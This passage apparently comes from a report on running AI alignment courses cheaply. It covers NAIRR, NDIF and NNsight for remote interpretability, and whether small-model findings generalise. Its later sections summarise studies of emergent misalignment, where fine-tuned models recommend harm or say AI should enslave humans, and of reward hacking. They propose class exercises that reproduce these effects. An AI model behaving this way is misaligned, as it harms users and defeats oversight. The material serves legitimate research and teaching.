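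Small colleges can get allocations too. In a forum post, Vasiliy Znamenskiy of the Borough of Manhattan Community College announced an approved project to train students and faculty, and invited them to share the access (Znamenskiy, *NAIRR Pilot*). But local staffing seems to be a common worry. The opening keynote at a June 2026 conference on NAIRR Classroom, from Towson University, was titled "Faculty Ready, Institution Not" (Northern Kentucky University, *NAIRR Pilot Classroom Expansion Conference for Research-Emerging Institutions with Large Computing Programs*, 2026).

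### A course with 191 students

In spring 2025, 191 students in Fraida Fund's course at New York University learned to build and run machine learning systems on Chameleon, a public cloud for computing research and education. They did a four- to five-hour lab each week and a group project. *Teaching and Learning ML Ops/Systems on Chameleon* (Fund, 2025) reports that students were able to complete the labs, though staff had to fix some problems.

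Fund chose Chameleon because students needed control over networks and storage as well as GPUs, without the risk of a large bill. The most expensive lab work by a single student would have cost $665 on AWS. The projects used 5,446 hours on machines with GPUs, about 29 per student, along with more than 70,000 hours of ordinary computing. Fund estimates that the projects would have cost $136 per student on AWS, though this estimate is rougher than the one for the labs.

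An alignment course usually doesn't need that much control. Fund notes that Colab or a conventional cluster is enough to run Python code and notebooks, which is all that most of the exercises in this report require.

Fund calls the last days before the course's deadlines "wild" and found the timelines hard to get right. Some students followed the lab instructions without trying to understand them. Fund planned to add more guidance to the labs and more intermediate deadlines to the projects, which would also spread out demand for the machines. Fund advises other instructors to try the whole sequence of labs and reserve resources in advance.

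Supporting students also took a lot of work. Besides office hours with Fund and two teaching assistants, the class had an online forum, which had over 700 discussions and more than 3,000 posts by the end of the semester. This fits the prediction from Charles University that teaching staff would run short before GPUs. Fund has published the course materials, so another instructor could at least reuse the setup instructions.

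### Whether national access will last

NAIRR has grown quickly. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that it had reached more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students by early 2026, and mentions NDIF among the projects that use its machines. By September the pilot had supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, counts about 900 research teams and educators. The student count is more useful for judging the Classroom track, but it doesn't show how many students finished a course or how much GPU time each had.

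NSF is turning the pilot into a long-term service. It has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The center will run a single website for finding and requesting resources, train users, and coordinate the organizations that supply the machines. This could make applications easier, but the award pays for coordination and support, so it probably won't add many GPUs by itself.

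More capacity may come from a $100 million program of state and regional hubs that NSF announced in August 2026. The hubs will serve students and educators as well as researchers, and NSF will start with ten (Bennet, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*, 2026). NSF has also given $9 million to a three-year project led by UCLA that will let people use several national computing centers from a browser (Bruch, *New NSF Interactive Discovery Laboratory Includes Team from San Diego Supercomputer Center*, 2026). An instructor planning a course for 2027 can't rely on either yet.

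Public programs can also lose resources. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the NVIDIA, Amazon and Google clouds as "On Pause" within NAIRR, while many federally funded machines remained available. A course that requests a government-funded machine is therefore less vulnerable to a donor's change of plans than one that requests a company's cloud.

Government funding has its own end dates. Allen and Taufer point out that NSF's current award for ACCESS, which distributes time on many national research computers, runs out in 2027. FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million* reports that Congress hadn't authorized a full-scale version of NAIRR when NSF invited bids for its operations center. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* warns that the number of researchers who need these machines and the cost of hardware are rising faster than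 public investment.

A local cluster with a reservation is more reliable for weekly assignments. National allocations make more sense for final projects, where a late start or a smaller award matters less, and for universities that have no suitable GPUs of their own.

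## Shared remote access to the inside of large models

A student with time on a university cluster still has to load a model before studying it. That takes seconds for an 8B model, but Llama 3.1 405B fills most of a node with eight H200s. If 60 students each had a private copy for a three-hour lab, renting the nodes from Runpod would cost about $7,600, compared with $127 for one node shared by the whole class. The GPUs in the private nodes would be idle most of the time while students typed.

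The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open-weight models loaded on GPUs and lets many researchers and students read and change activations in the same copy of a model. Users need a laptop, an internet connection and a free account. A team at Northeastern University in Boston develops the service, which runs on the GPUs of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois.

Supporters see NDIF as filling a gap between commercial APIs and computing clusters. Commercial APIs share large models efficiently but don't give access to the activations. Clusters allow almost any experiment but allocate computing in large blocks, whereas a task on NDIF can take a fraction of a second, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. David Bau, the Northeastern computer scientist who directs NDIF, argued in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024) that most academics can't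 do research on models above about 100 billion parameters, even when anyone can download the weights.

### From a student's code to an answer

Students write their experiments with NNsight, a free Python library that extends PyTorch. Its main feature is the tracing context, an indented block of code that applies to one run of the model. Inside the block, a student can read or change the inputs and outputs of any part of the model.

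In the three-neuron example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the student names a model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a part of it, the final step of the MLP in layer 16. (The MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.) The intervention takes three lines of code. The first opens the tracing context with the prompt "The truth is the" and the setting `remote=True`, which sends the work to NDIF. The second sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 at the last token. The third calls `.save()` on the model's output.

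NNsight doesn't run these lines as soon as Python reaches them. In the version the paper describes, it first turns them into an intervention graph, which records each operation and its inputs. The model has a graph of the same kind, and two types of link connect the two graphs. A getter copies a value from the model into the student's code, and a setter puts a value from the student's code back into the model. In the example, a getter fetches the numbers entering the MLP step, the student's code overwrites three of them, and a setter returns them before the step runs.

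These links can't form a loop. A student can't use the output of layer 20 to change layer 16 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on what layer 16 produces. The student would have to save the value from one run and use it in another.

NNsight then converts the graph to JSON, a text format for data, and sends it to NDIF. A server there passes it to the GPUs that hold the model. A very large model is split across several GPUs, each of which holds a slice of the parameters and receives the full graph. As the model processes the prompt, the student's operations run at the layers they refer to. Only the saved values return to the laptop, where the student's code finds the token with the highest score and prints "lie".

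Ordinary PyTorch code needs six lines for the same intervention, so NNsight saves little typing. Its greater benefit is that the same code runs on the student's own machine without `remote=True`, so students can develop an experiment on GPT-2 and then send it to a 70B model on NDIF. They may have to edit some names, because GPT-2 and Llama label their layers differently. *NDIF*, a conference abstract by the NDIF team, reports that a companion tool called NNterp makes such experiments easier to move between models.

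### What has changed since the paper

Newer versions of NNsight no longer work this way. According to NNsight's *llms.md*, a guide for coding agents, they take the code out of the block, compile it and run it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code reads the output of layer 16, the thread pauses until the model has computed it, then receives the actual numbers and continues.

This makes experiments behave more like ordinary Python. An `if` statement can depend on the value of an activation, and anything the code prints during a remote run comes back as a log message, which helps with debugging. But the code has to access layers in the order the model runs them. A student who tries to access layer 5 and then layer 2 gets an error or a stalled program, because layer 2 has already run. It is also easy to forget `.save()`, and unsaved values disappear when the block ends.

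The current NNsight release, version 0.8.4 from 23 November 2026, can also break older assignments. In the guide's examples, a GPT-2 layer returns a group of items, and the code takes the first one to get the activations. The quick-start section on the package's download page shows the same layer returning a single array, whose first item is the first prompt. Older code that sets a layer to zero for a batch of 32 prompts could therefore change only one of them without causing an error.

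Instructors should pin the NNsight version in their notebooks and rerun every assignment before the semester. Classes that use coding agents should also install NNsight's add-ons for Claude Code and Codex, which give the agents up-to-date instructions. Without them, an agent may write code for an older version.

### Sharing one model safely

When 60 students share a model, one student's changes must not affect another's results. NDIF protects against this mainly by limiting each intervention to the activations in one run, so the stored model doesn't change. Students who want to work with the parameters get a copy.

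Some models also require permission from their developers. NNsight has to fetch a description of the model from Hugging Face, which distributes the weights, before it can send a request, so a student without permission on Hugging Face can't use the model on NDIF either. Approval can take time, and students should apply well before the first lab.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also use the intervention graph to argue that NDIF is safe. They compare NDIF with Garçon, an internal Anthropic system that let researchers run arbitrary code on a model. They considered sharing a model unsafe under those conditions, so each Garçon user needed a private copy. NNsight now runs users' Python code directly, so NDIF needs another way to block harmful code, such as limiting what it can call. This matters little for ordinary coursework, but a group with confidential data should ask NDIF how it separates users.

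### How fast NDIF is

The paper's speed tests use activation patching, a common type of intervention in which researchers copy an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measure how the output changes. One example in NNsight's guide copies an activation from "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of" into "Shaquille O'Neal plays the sport of". If the answer moves from basketball toward soccer, the activation carried information about the athlete.

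Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues patched OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, using a batch of 32 sentences. They did this on a node with four H100s, where they had to load each model first, and on an NDIF server, where loading time was negligible because the models were already in memory. Loading time on the node rose almost in proportion to model size. Communication with NDIF added a roughly constant delay to the patching, but NDIF was faster overall for models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

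The 3B threshold matters less to a student who already has a suitable GPU. It most likely reflects one experiment per load, but a student usually loads a model once and runs many experiments. If loading time is proportional to model size and equals NDIF's delay at 3B, loading a model of *N* billion parameters takes as long as *N*/3 delays. Working locally then becomes faster after about three experiments on an 8B model and 22 on a 66B model. NDIF is therefore most valuable for models too large for any GPU the student can get.

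The paper also compares NDIF with Petals, a service that spreads a model's layers over volunteers' computers. Petals lets users change activations only on their own machines, so the activations have to travel to the user and back at every layer where the user intervenes. NDIF makes the change where the model runs. The team ran private copies of both systems on a server with one A6000, over a connection of about 60 MB per second. The two systems performed similarly on ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was much faster at patching.

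NDIF's developers ran this test themselves, and it doesn't show how either public service performs with many users. But the difference in design makes the result believable. In a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, one layer's activations for 32 prompts of 15 tokens take up about 16 MB, and sending them both ways over that connection takes half a second for every layer the student changes.

### Keeping downloads small

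NDIF can also be slow if students save too much. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with a width of 16,384. At 2 bytes per number, saving one activation vector per layer takes 126 × 16,384 × 2 bytes, or about 4.1 MB per token. The table applies this to 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, using the connection speed from the Petals test.

| What the student saves | Size | Download time |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer, every token | 413 GB | 1 hour 55 minutes |
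| Every layer, last token only | 4.1 GB | 69 seconds |
| One layer, every token | 3.3 GB | 55 seconds |
| One layer, last token only | 33 MB | About half a second |
| One score per prompt | 4 KB | Negligible |

Most class exercises need only the last two rows. A student can train a probe on one layer's activations at the last token, and patching often needs only the change in one answer's score relative to another's. NDIF can calculate that change before sending anything back.

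Even the three-neuron example downloads more than it needs. It downloads a score for each of Llama's roughly 128,000 possible tokens at every position in the prompt, about 1.3 MB in total, and then finds the highest-scoring token on the laptop. The code in the newer guide finds that token inside the tracing context and downloads a single number. The difference hardly matters for one prompt, but prompts totaling 100,000 tokens would produce 26 GB of scores.

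### Teaching with NDIF

In spring 2026, students in Northeastern University's (2026) Neural Mechanics course used NDIF to study how language models represent concepts. Each team was meant to include a PhD student from a field outside computer science, at least one graduate student in computer science or machine learning, and a mentor from Bau's lab. The goal was a publishable research paper. Students needed to know linear algebra, probability, deep learning and PyTorch.

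The first lab used the logit lens. A language model normally turns the activations from its last layer into a prediction of the next token. The logit lens applies the same step to earlier layers to show what the model would have predicted there. *Neural Mechanics Week 1* (Bau, 2026) demonstrated it on Llama 3.1 8B with the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". The top prediction was "Miles" at layers 23 to 29, "horn" at layer 30, and "trumpet" at the last layer.

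Workbench, NDIF's browser interface, lets students try this without writing code. They choose a model, type a sentence with the last word missing, and get a colored grid of predictions for each layer and token. NDIF opened Workbench as a public beta in October 2025 and presented it as a way to explore a 405B model (NDIF, 2025). It would suit a philosophy or policy course, and a technical course could use it on the first day, before students have installed any software. At Northeastern, the class then moved from Workbench to a Colab notebook, and each student needed an NDIF key and a Hugging Face token.

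In one exercise in Northeastern University's *Week 1*, a model translates French words into Chinese, and English words appear in its middle layers. Students have to design experiments that distinguish three possible explanations: the model translates through English, the prediction step favors English words, or the effect comes from how the model splits text into tokens. This is good preparation for alignment work, where it is easy to read too much into a striking picture of a model's internals.

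In another exercise, students compare how models of different sizes complete puns. Given "I used to be a banker, but I lost", a model might predict "my job", but with a few similar puns earlier in the prompt, it might predict "interest". Shared access is most useful for this sort of comparison, since students can run the 8B model from the first lab without it, on a rented RTX 4090 for 89 cents an hour.

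Later weeks covered steering a model (by adding activations), activation patching, probes, and circuits (groups of components that together carry out a task). An alignment course could keep those methods and change the prompts. For instance, students could ask a model the same question with and without the user's opinion, then use patching to find the layers where the opinion affects the answer.

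Neural Mechanics shows that a course can run on NDIF, but it had unusually good support because the people who build the service taught it and mentored the teams. The university invited students to join a study of how much they learned, and the results would be more useful to other instructors than the schedule alone.

Instructors elsewhere can build on existing teaching materials. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues credit Callum McDougall with an NNsight tutorial in the materials for ARENA 3.0, a training program for alignment research engineers. NDIF also develops workshops and teaching materials with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

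### Which models NDIF runs

NDIF offers far fewer models than Hugging Face, and most are old. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* features Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J-6B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF's *Get Started* also lists smaller Llama 3.1 models and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-J dates from 2021, Llama 3.1 from July 2024, and even gpt-oss from August 2025.

Older models are useful for teaching because students can check their results against published research and instructors can reuse assignments. Thinking Machines dropped Llama from Tinker in June 2026, but a class can still study it on NDIF. Students who want to know how the newest open-weight models behave, however, may not find them on NDIF.

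Large models may also not be ready when a class starts. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* labels Llama 3.1 8B and 70B "hot" and the 405B model and DeepSeek-R1 "warm". This probably means the first two stay loaded while the others need time to start. The page lists one node with eight H200s and six nodes with four A40s each.

The H200 node has 1,128 GB of memory, so it can't hold both Llama 3.1 405B, which takes up 810 GB, and DeepSeek-R1, whose 671 billion parameters need 671 GB even at 8 bits. A class lab using one model could conflict with someone's research on the other. The 70B model needs only 140 GB and fits on an A40 node, which makes it a safer choice for weekly assignments.

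NDIF can also load other models on request, including checkpoints from partway through a model's training. A class could use these checkpoints to study when a behavior first appears. An instructor should arrange any such request with NDIF before the semester, especially for a large model that has to stay loaded for several weeks.

### Who may use it

NDIF's pages seem inconsistent about access. *Get Started* describes all models as "open for public use", but according to *The Fabric*, the computing resources "will be available" to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. Those users will create accounts through CILogin, which lets people sign in with their university accounts.

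The statements are compatible if one concerns models and the other concerns people. Anyone with an NDIF account can use any hosted model without applying separately to NDIF, though they may still need the developer's permission. The US rule would determine who gets an account for the NSF-funded machines. This fits the project's goal, which NSF described as giving US researchers access to advanced language models.

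It is less clear whether the rule already applies. NDIF's *The Fabric* states it in the future tense, but *Remote Execution*, the documentation for lmprobe, an independent tool that connects to NDIF, warns that access is currently limited to users based in the US. NDIF's wording should carry more weight than a third party's, but an instructor abroad should have a student test an account before planning a course around it.

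The planned rule is looser than NAIRR Classroom's, which requires everyone to be physically in the US. A student taking a Northeastern course from another country would have a US affiliation, and a class at a foreign university might qualify through a US collaborator. NNsight has no location or affiliation restriction, so a university outside the US can run the same assignments on its own GPUs.

### Queues and outages

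A remote request waits in a queue for its model before it runs. Suppose 60 students each send 500 prompts as separate requests, and each request takes one second. If NDIF handled them one at a time, the class would need more than eight hours. Putting 32 prompts in each request would cut the number of requests from 30,000 to 960. Even if each of these larger requests took five seconds, the class would need 80 minutes. The actual wait may be shorter because NDIF can serve several users at once, or longer if other people's experiments are in the queue.

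NNsight can also combine several runs into one session, which waits in the queue only once. In the basketball example, one session can record the first athlete's activation, get the normal answer for the second, and then insert the activation. Students can also submit a job without keeping their program waiting and collect the result later.

An outage the night before a deadline would affect the whole class, since everyone depends on the same service. NNsight has a command that shows which models are available, and an instructor should run it before each lab. For homework, saving activations early helps, as it does with free notebooks. lmprobe, a tool for training probes, can collect activations from Llama 3.1 70B through NDIF and store them on the student's computer. Its developers haven't fully tested its remote features, so a version of the exercise for a small model is still worth having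 as a fallback.

### What students can train

NDIF supports more training than an ordinary API. Students can calculate gradients for activations inside the model and train a small added component while the original model stays fixed.

Long training runs are still a poor use of a shared model. NDIF doesn't add anyone's changes to the stored parameters, so students have to save whatever they train. A set of LoRA matrices like the 34 MB example for Llama 2 7B is small enough to download, but fine-tuning on Tinker or a rented GPU is simpler.

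Probes suit NDIF better. The activations from one layer of Llama 3.1 405B at the last token of 2,000 prompts take up 66 MB, and a laptop can train a probe on them. A class could use the probe to test whether the model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones, without retraining the model.

### Why proprietary models are missing

NDIF doesn't give access to the inside of Claude or GPT, because their developers keep the weights secret. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that a company could use the same system to open its models to researchers without handing over the weights. NDIF lists no company's model on those terms, so a course on proprietary models still has to use black-box methods.

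Bau suggested that a host could prevent theft by limiting how much data leaves the system, so that copying a model would take many months. Such a limit might also hamper research. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at 16 bits per parameter, so to make copying it take six months, the host would have to limit all users combined to about 127 KB per second. At that speed, downloading the activations from every layer of a model like Llama 3.1 405B would take half a minute per token, so students would have to do nearly all their analysis on the host's machines.

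### How long the funding lasts

NDIF is free because the US government pays for it. NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a record of the award, shows that the grant runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028 and that the government had committed $6.2 million by August 2025. The grant covers courses through most of spring 2028, but an instructor planning for fall 2028 can't assume the service will still exist or be free.

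The software would remain available after the grant ends, because NDIF publishes the code for its servers as well as for NNsight. A university with suitable GPUs, such as Utah, could run its own version. The university would need someone to maintain the service, but its classes could keep using the same assignments.

### Neuronpedia and other tools

Neuronpedia also lets users look inside models from a browser. It hosts sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations into features that each ideally represent one concept. Its collection covers models from the Gemma 3, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and gpt-oss families, several of which are newer than anything on NDIF's lists.

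Neuronpedia's *Interpretability Explorer* links to tools for steering a model and for tracing the steps that lead to an answer. These tools are easier for beginners than NNsight, but they let students study features only in models that already have a trained autoencoder. With NNsight, students can write almost any experiment, including ones that no existing tool supports.

A course can use both Neuronpedia and NNsight. In the second week of Neural Mechanics, teams could explore their topic with either the logit lens or Neuronpedia. An alignment class could look for a feature related to flattery on Neuronpedia, then use NNsight to change it in a small Gemma model and see whether the answers become more honest.

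## Do lessons from small models and a few families hold more widely?

In courses built on free notebooks, students mostly study models of 1B to 8B parameters, while NDIF exists largely because some researchers think models of that size aren't enough. The two sides often misunderstand each other, because "small models are fine for teaching" can mean either that the methods a student learns on a small model, such as activation patching or LoRA fine-tuning, also work on a large one, or that whatever the student finds in the small model is true of other models.

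The claim that methods learned on small models carry over to larger ones is easy to defend, since the code barely changes with model size. But some effects barely appear in small models. A student who gets no result may have made a mistake, or may have done everything correctly on a model too small to show the effect, and a beginner can't easily tell which.

Whether the findings carry over is an empirical question, and the answer differs from one finding to the next.

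### Researchers use small models too

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how far research on model internals lags behind the models. They started with 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of the field and kept the 184 that experimented on the internals of open-weight transformers. For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing earns about 25 percent.

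In 60.6 percent of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored under 40 percent. The size gap also grew. In 2019 and 2020, the median open-weight model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

The count has some problems. All the papers come from one survey's reference list, the team estimated some missing scores from models of similar size, and the same team built NDIF to close the gap it was measuring. The count also stops in 2024, and small models have improved a lot since then. Even Llama 3.1 8B scores well above 40 percent, so the MMLU figure would probably look better today. But the size gap may be no smaller, because Tinker now offers an open-weight model of 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times the size of the largest Llama on NDIF.

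A student working on a 1B model is doing roughly what many published researchers did. But much of what the course teaches about how language models work internally comes from weak models, and students should know that when they read the papers.

### Emergent misalignment in small models

Emergent misalignment is a good test case because many teams have repeated it. Betley, Warncke and colleagues report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that fine-tuning models on insecure code led them to recommend harmful acts and say that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code.

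Turner and colleagues made the effect cheap enough to reproduce in a class. They replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and produced misalignment in models from 0.5B to 32B parameters. These datasets work better than insecure code and leave the models more coherent, so a judge is less likely to mistake a damaged model's rambling for misalignment. Harvard's $40 entry homework, described in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, builds on this work and was possible only because the effect appears in such small models.

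Emergent misalignment may still be weaker in small models. In the supplement to their paper, Betley and colleagues report "very consistent results" that larger and more capable models show more of it. GPT-4o mini showed almost none after training on insecure code. The researchers suspect that a model has to infer a malicious intention behind the training data, which would be difficult for a weak model.

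In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested this on 12 open-weight models with 4B to 671B parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A judge scored the completions from 0 to 10, and the difference between the two copies' scores measured emergent misalignment. They ran the whole experiment twice with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples.

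Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B parameters) and Qwen3-235B, were significantly worse on both seeds. Three more were worse on one seed. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned, although larger ones still changed more.

A class that fine-tunes an 8B model on the insecure code from "Emergent Misalignment" will probably get a null result. Bad medical advice is much more likely to show an effect, but the effect is less surprising because advice that endangers patients is already close to test questions about safety and harm.

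### Size or family

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found no clear relation between model size and misalignment in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight behaviors, including deception, flattery and discrimination. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained on bad medical answers has only learned its task if it answers medical questions badly.

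In the table, a score of 0 means that fine-tuning didn't change the model's behavior, and 1 is the worst possible result. The last column shows how far the share of coherent answers fell.

| Model | Misalignment score | Fall in coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 23 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 11 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 27 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 14 points |
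| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 17 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 13 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 1 point |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | Almost none |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation for insecure code depends mostly on models above 200B, and Domingues and colleagues tested nothing above 70B. But the results for Qwen3 do conflict. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which medical data made about 42 percent of the 32B model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 9 percent of the 8B model's. In the table, the 8B model is slightly worse than the 32B model.

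The training setup may also explain some of the differences between families. Qwen3.8 27B looks almost immune, but LoRA changed the attention part of only 16 of its 64 layers, because the other 48 use a different design. Ministral 3 14B lost nearly 7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its score may reflect general damage to the model. Each result also comes from a single seed.

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, is another possible cause. A model can look resistant to misalignment simply because training changed it less. Domingues and colleagues used the same rate for every model, while Schreiber and Goldstein chose one for each. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3 percent of the default rate, 76.5 percent of the misalignment disappeared, but the model still learned nearly all of its task.

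Even so, the table is useful to a class with little money. Gemma 3 4B and 12B have nearly the same score, and the two Qwen3 models are 0.04 apart, but Ministral 3 14B scores more than twice as high as Gemma 3 12B. Below 70B, students will probably learn more from a second family than from a larger model in the first.

### Findings that depend on the dataset

Testing a finding on more models may not reveal that it comes from a quirk of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to cure the model, which then resisted further attempts to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. A class could have repeated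 the original experiment on ten models and found the same false cure in each.

White-box findings can have the same problem. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* argues that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets learn the same internal direction, a pattern of activations that researchers can add or remove to control the misbehavior. If that held generally, students could find the direction once and reuse it.

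Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misalignment directions are similar mainly when they come from similar datasets. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between the directions from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model even made it worse.

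The format of the data had a large effect too. The team rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Moving the datasets away from their original format cut misalignment by about half on average for those that started as advice or chat, while insecure code became more harmful when it looked like advice. <br>

Li and colleagues also found a pattern that held across models. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how close each test question's activations were to those of the training data. After fine-tuning, closer questions got more harmful answers in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The six models came from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families, but all had between 14B and 32B parameters. A class could check whether the pattern holds in a 1B model, since the check needs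 only saved activations and a set of graded answers.

### Random rewards that improve Qwen

The strongest warning against relying on one model family comes from reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems using rewards that ranged from sensible to meaningless. Before training, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

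| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

A student who saw only the fourth row would think the reward was excellent. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten models from three families. Random and wrong rewards usually had no effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, and the OLMo models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Two published RL methods also produced strong gains on Qwen but often none on other models.

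Shao and colleagues favor an explanation based on clipping in GRPO, the RL algorithm they used. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for that problem, so rewards assigned by coin toss should cancel out. But clipping limits how much a token's probability can change in proportion to its old value. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 2 percent can rise only to 2.4 percent, while one at 90 percent never reaches its upper limit. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does.

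Qwen2.5-Math tends to write Python code while it reasons, although it can't run the code. It did this in 65 percent of its answers before training and in over 90 percent afterward, and its answers with code were more often correct. Training no longer reliably produced gains when clipping was turned off.

Shao and colleagues also forced models to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 36.8 to 15.2. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B also fell, from 41.6 to 22.2, so even a model's family doesn't reliably predict how it will react. Repeating this test would make a good first exercise because it needs no training.

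Other researchers dispute the explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of flawed rewards in RL, describes evidence that Qwen had seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark Qwen had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that the training makes Qwen retrieve memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead links the effect of clipping to entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are.

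The split between Qwen and other models isn't absolute either, since the review mentions gains on non-Qwen models. The prompt also matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, and the outcome differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came before the strings. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

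Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the simpler objection that the starting scores in many claims of this kind may be too low. They argue that RL should at least beat few-shot prompting, where the prompt includes a few solved examples, since that requires no training.

Without settling the debate, a class can guard against most of this by adding few-shot prompting as a baseline, testing on problems written after the model's training data ends, and training one more copy with random rewards. For a modest exercise, that extra copy costs about $4 at the Tinker prices used earlier.

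Reward hacking may also depend on the model family. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it, but Qwen models of similar size did not. Wong's exercise uses a 4B Qwen model, so an instructor who swaps in Llama should test it first.

The broader consequences of reward hacking are harder to reproduce. In *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, Golechha, Black and Bloom used open Olmo models to follow up on Anthropic's finding that hacking during training can lead to wider misalignment. A reader commented that misalignment rates were low on all but one of the tests, and that the results of one experiment seemed to conflict with Anthropic's.

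### Why courses end up with the same families

Qwen is the only model family that appears in all four large comparisons above, by Schreiber and Goldstein, Domingues and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Shao and colleagues. Llama appears in three of them, and Gemma and Olmo in two each. In 2025, Shao and colleagues called Qwen the "de facto choice" for open RL research and listed ten recent papers whose conclusions came from experiments centered on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

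Lessons from a few models may not hold more widely, partly because researchers choose models that show the effect they want to study. *Emergent misalignment on a budget* used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B because it had shown the most emergent misalignment of any open model, while Mistral and smaller models did poorly. This is a sensible way to get a result, but it makes the effect look more common than it is. An instructor who picks a model based on those papers inherits the same bias.

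Tools and hosting have a similar influence. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides ready-made sparse autoencoders for Gemma models, so a student can look up a feature on the first day. For a model family without them, someone has to train an autoencoder first, which could take up a whole project. NDIF gives Llama a similar advantage by keeping the 8B and 70B versions loaded. A class that uses both will probably study features in Gemma and interventions in Llama, and may never check whether its findings hold in the other family.

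Licensing makes some models slightly harder to obtain. Most Qwen models use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license, and anyone can download them immediately. Meta requires users to accept its own license and share contact details before downloading Llama. Olmo also uses Apache 2.0, and its developer publishes the training data, so students can check whether it contains their test questions.

Companies can narrow the choice further by changing which models they release or support. When Tinker dropped Llama, classes that used Tinker for training lost the family that appears most often alongside Qwen in these comparisons.

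### One exercise on three families

The following exercise tests whether fine-tuning on bad medical advice causes broader misbehavior in three model families at two sizes. Each model gets two fine-tuning runs, one on bad answers and one on good answers to the same questions. The good and bad answers should be about the same length, to avoid the mistake Rao and colleagues found.

The estimates scale up from Liu and colleagues' LoRA run, which took about an hour for a 7B model, and use Runpod's December prices for an H100. They are probably high, because researchers have fine-tuned models of up to 32B for this purpose in an hour or less on one 80 GB GPU.

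| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | GPU hours for four runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1B | 8B | 2.6 | $8–11 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B | 8B | 2.8 | $8–12 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B | 12B | 3.8 | $11–17 |
| Total | | | 9.2 | $27–40 |

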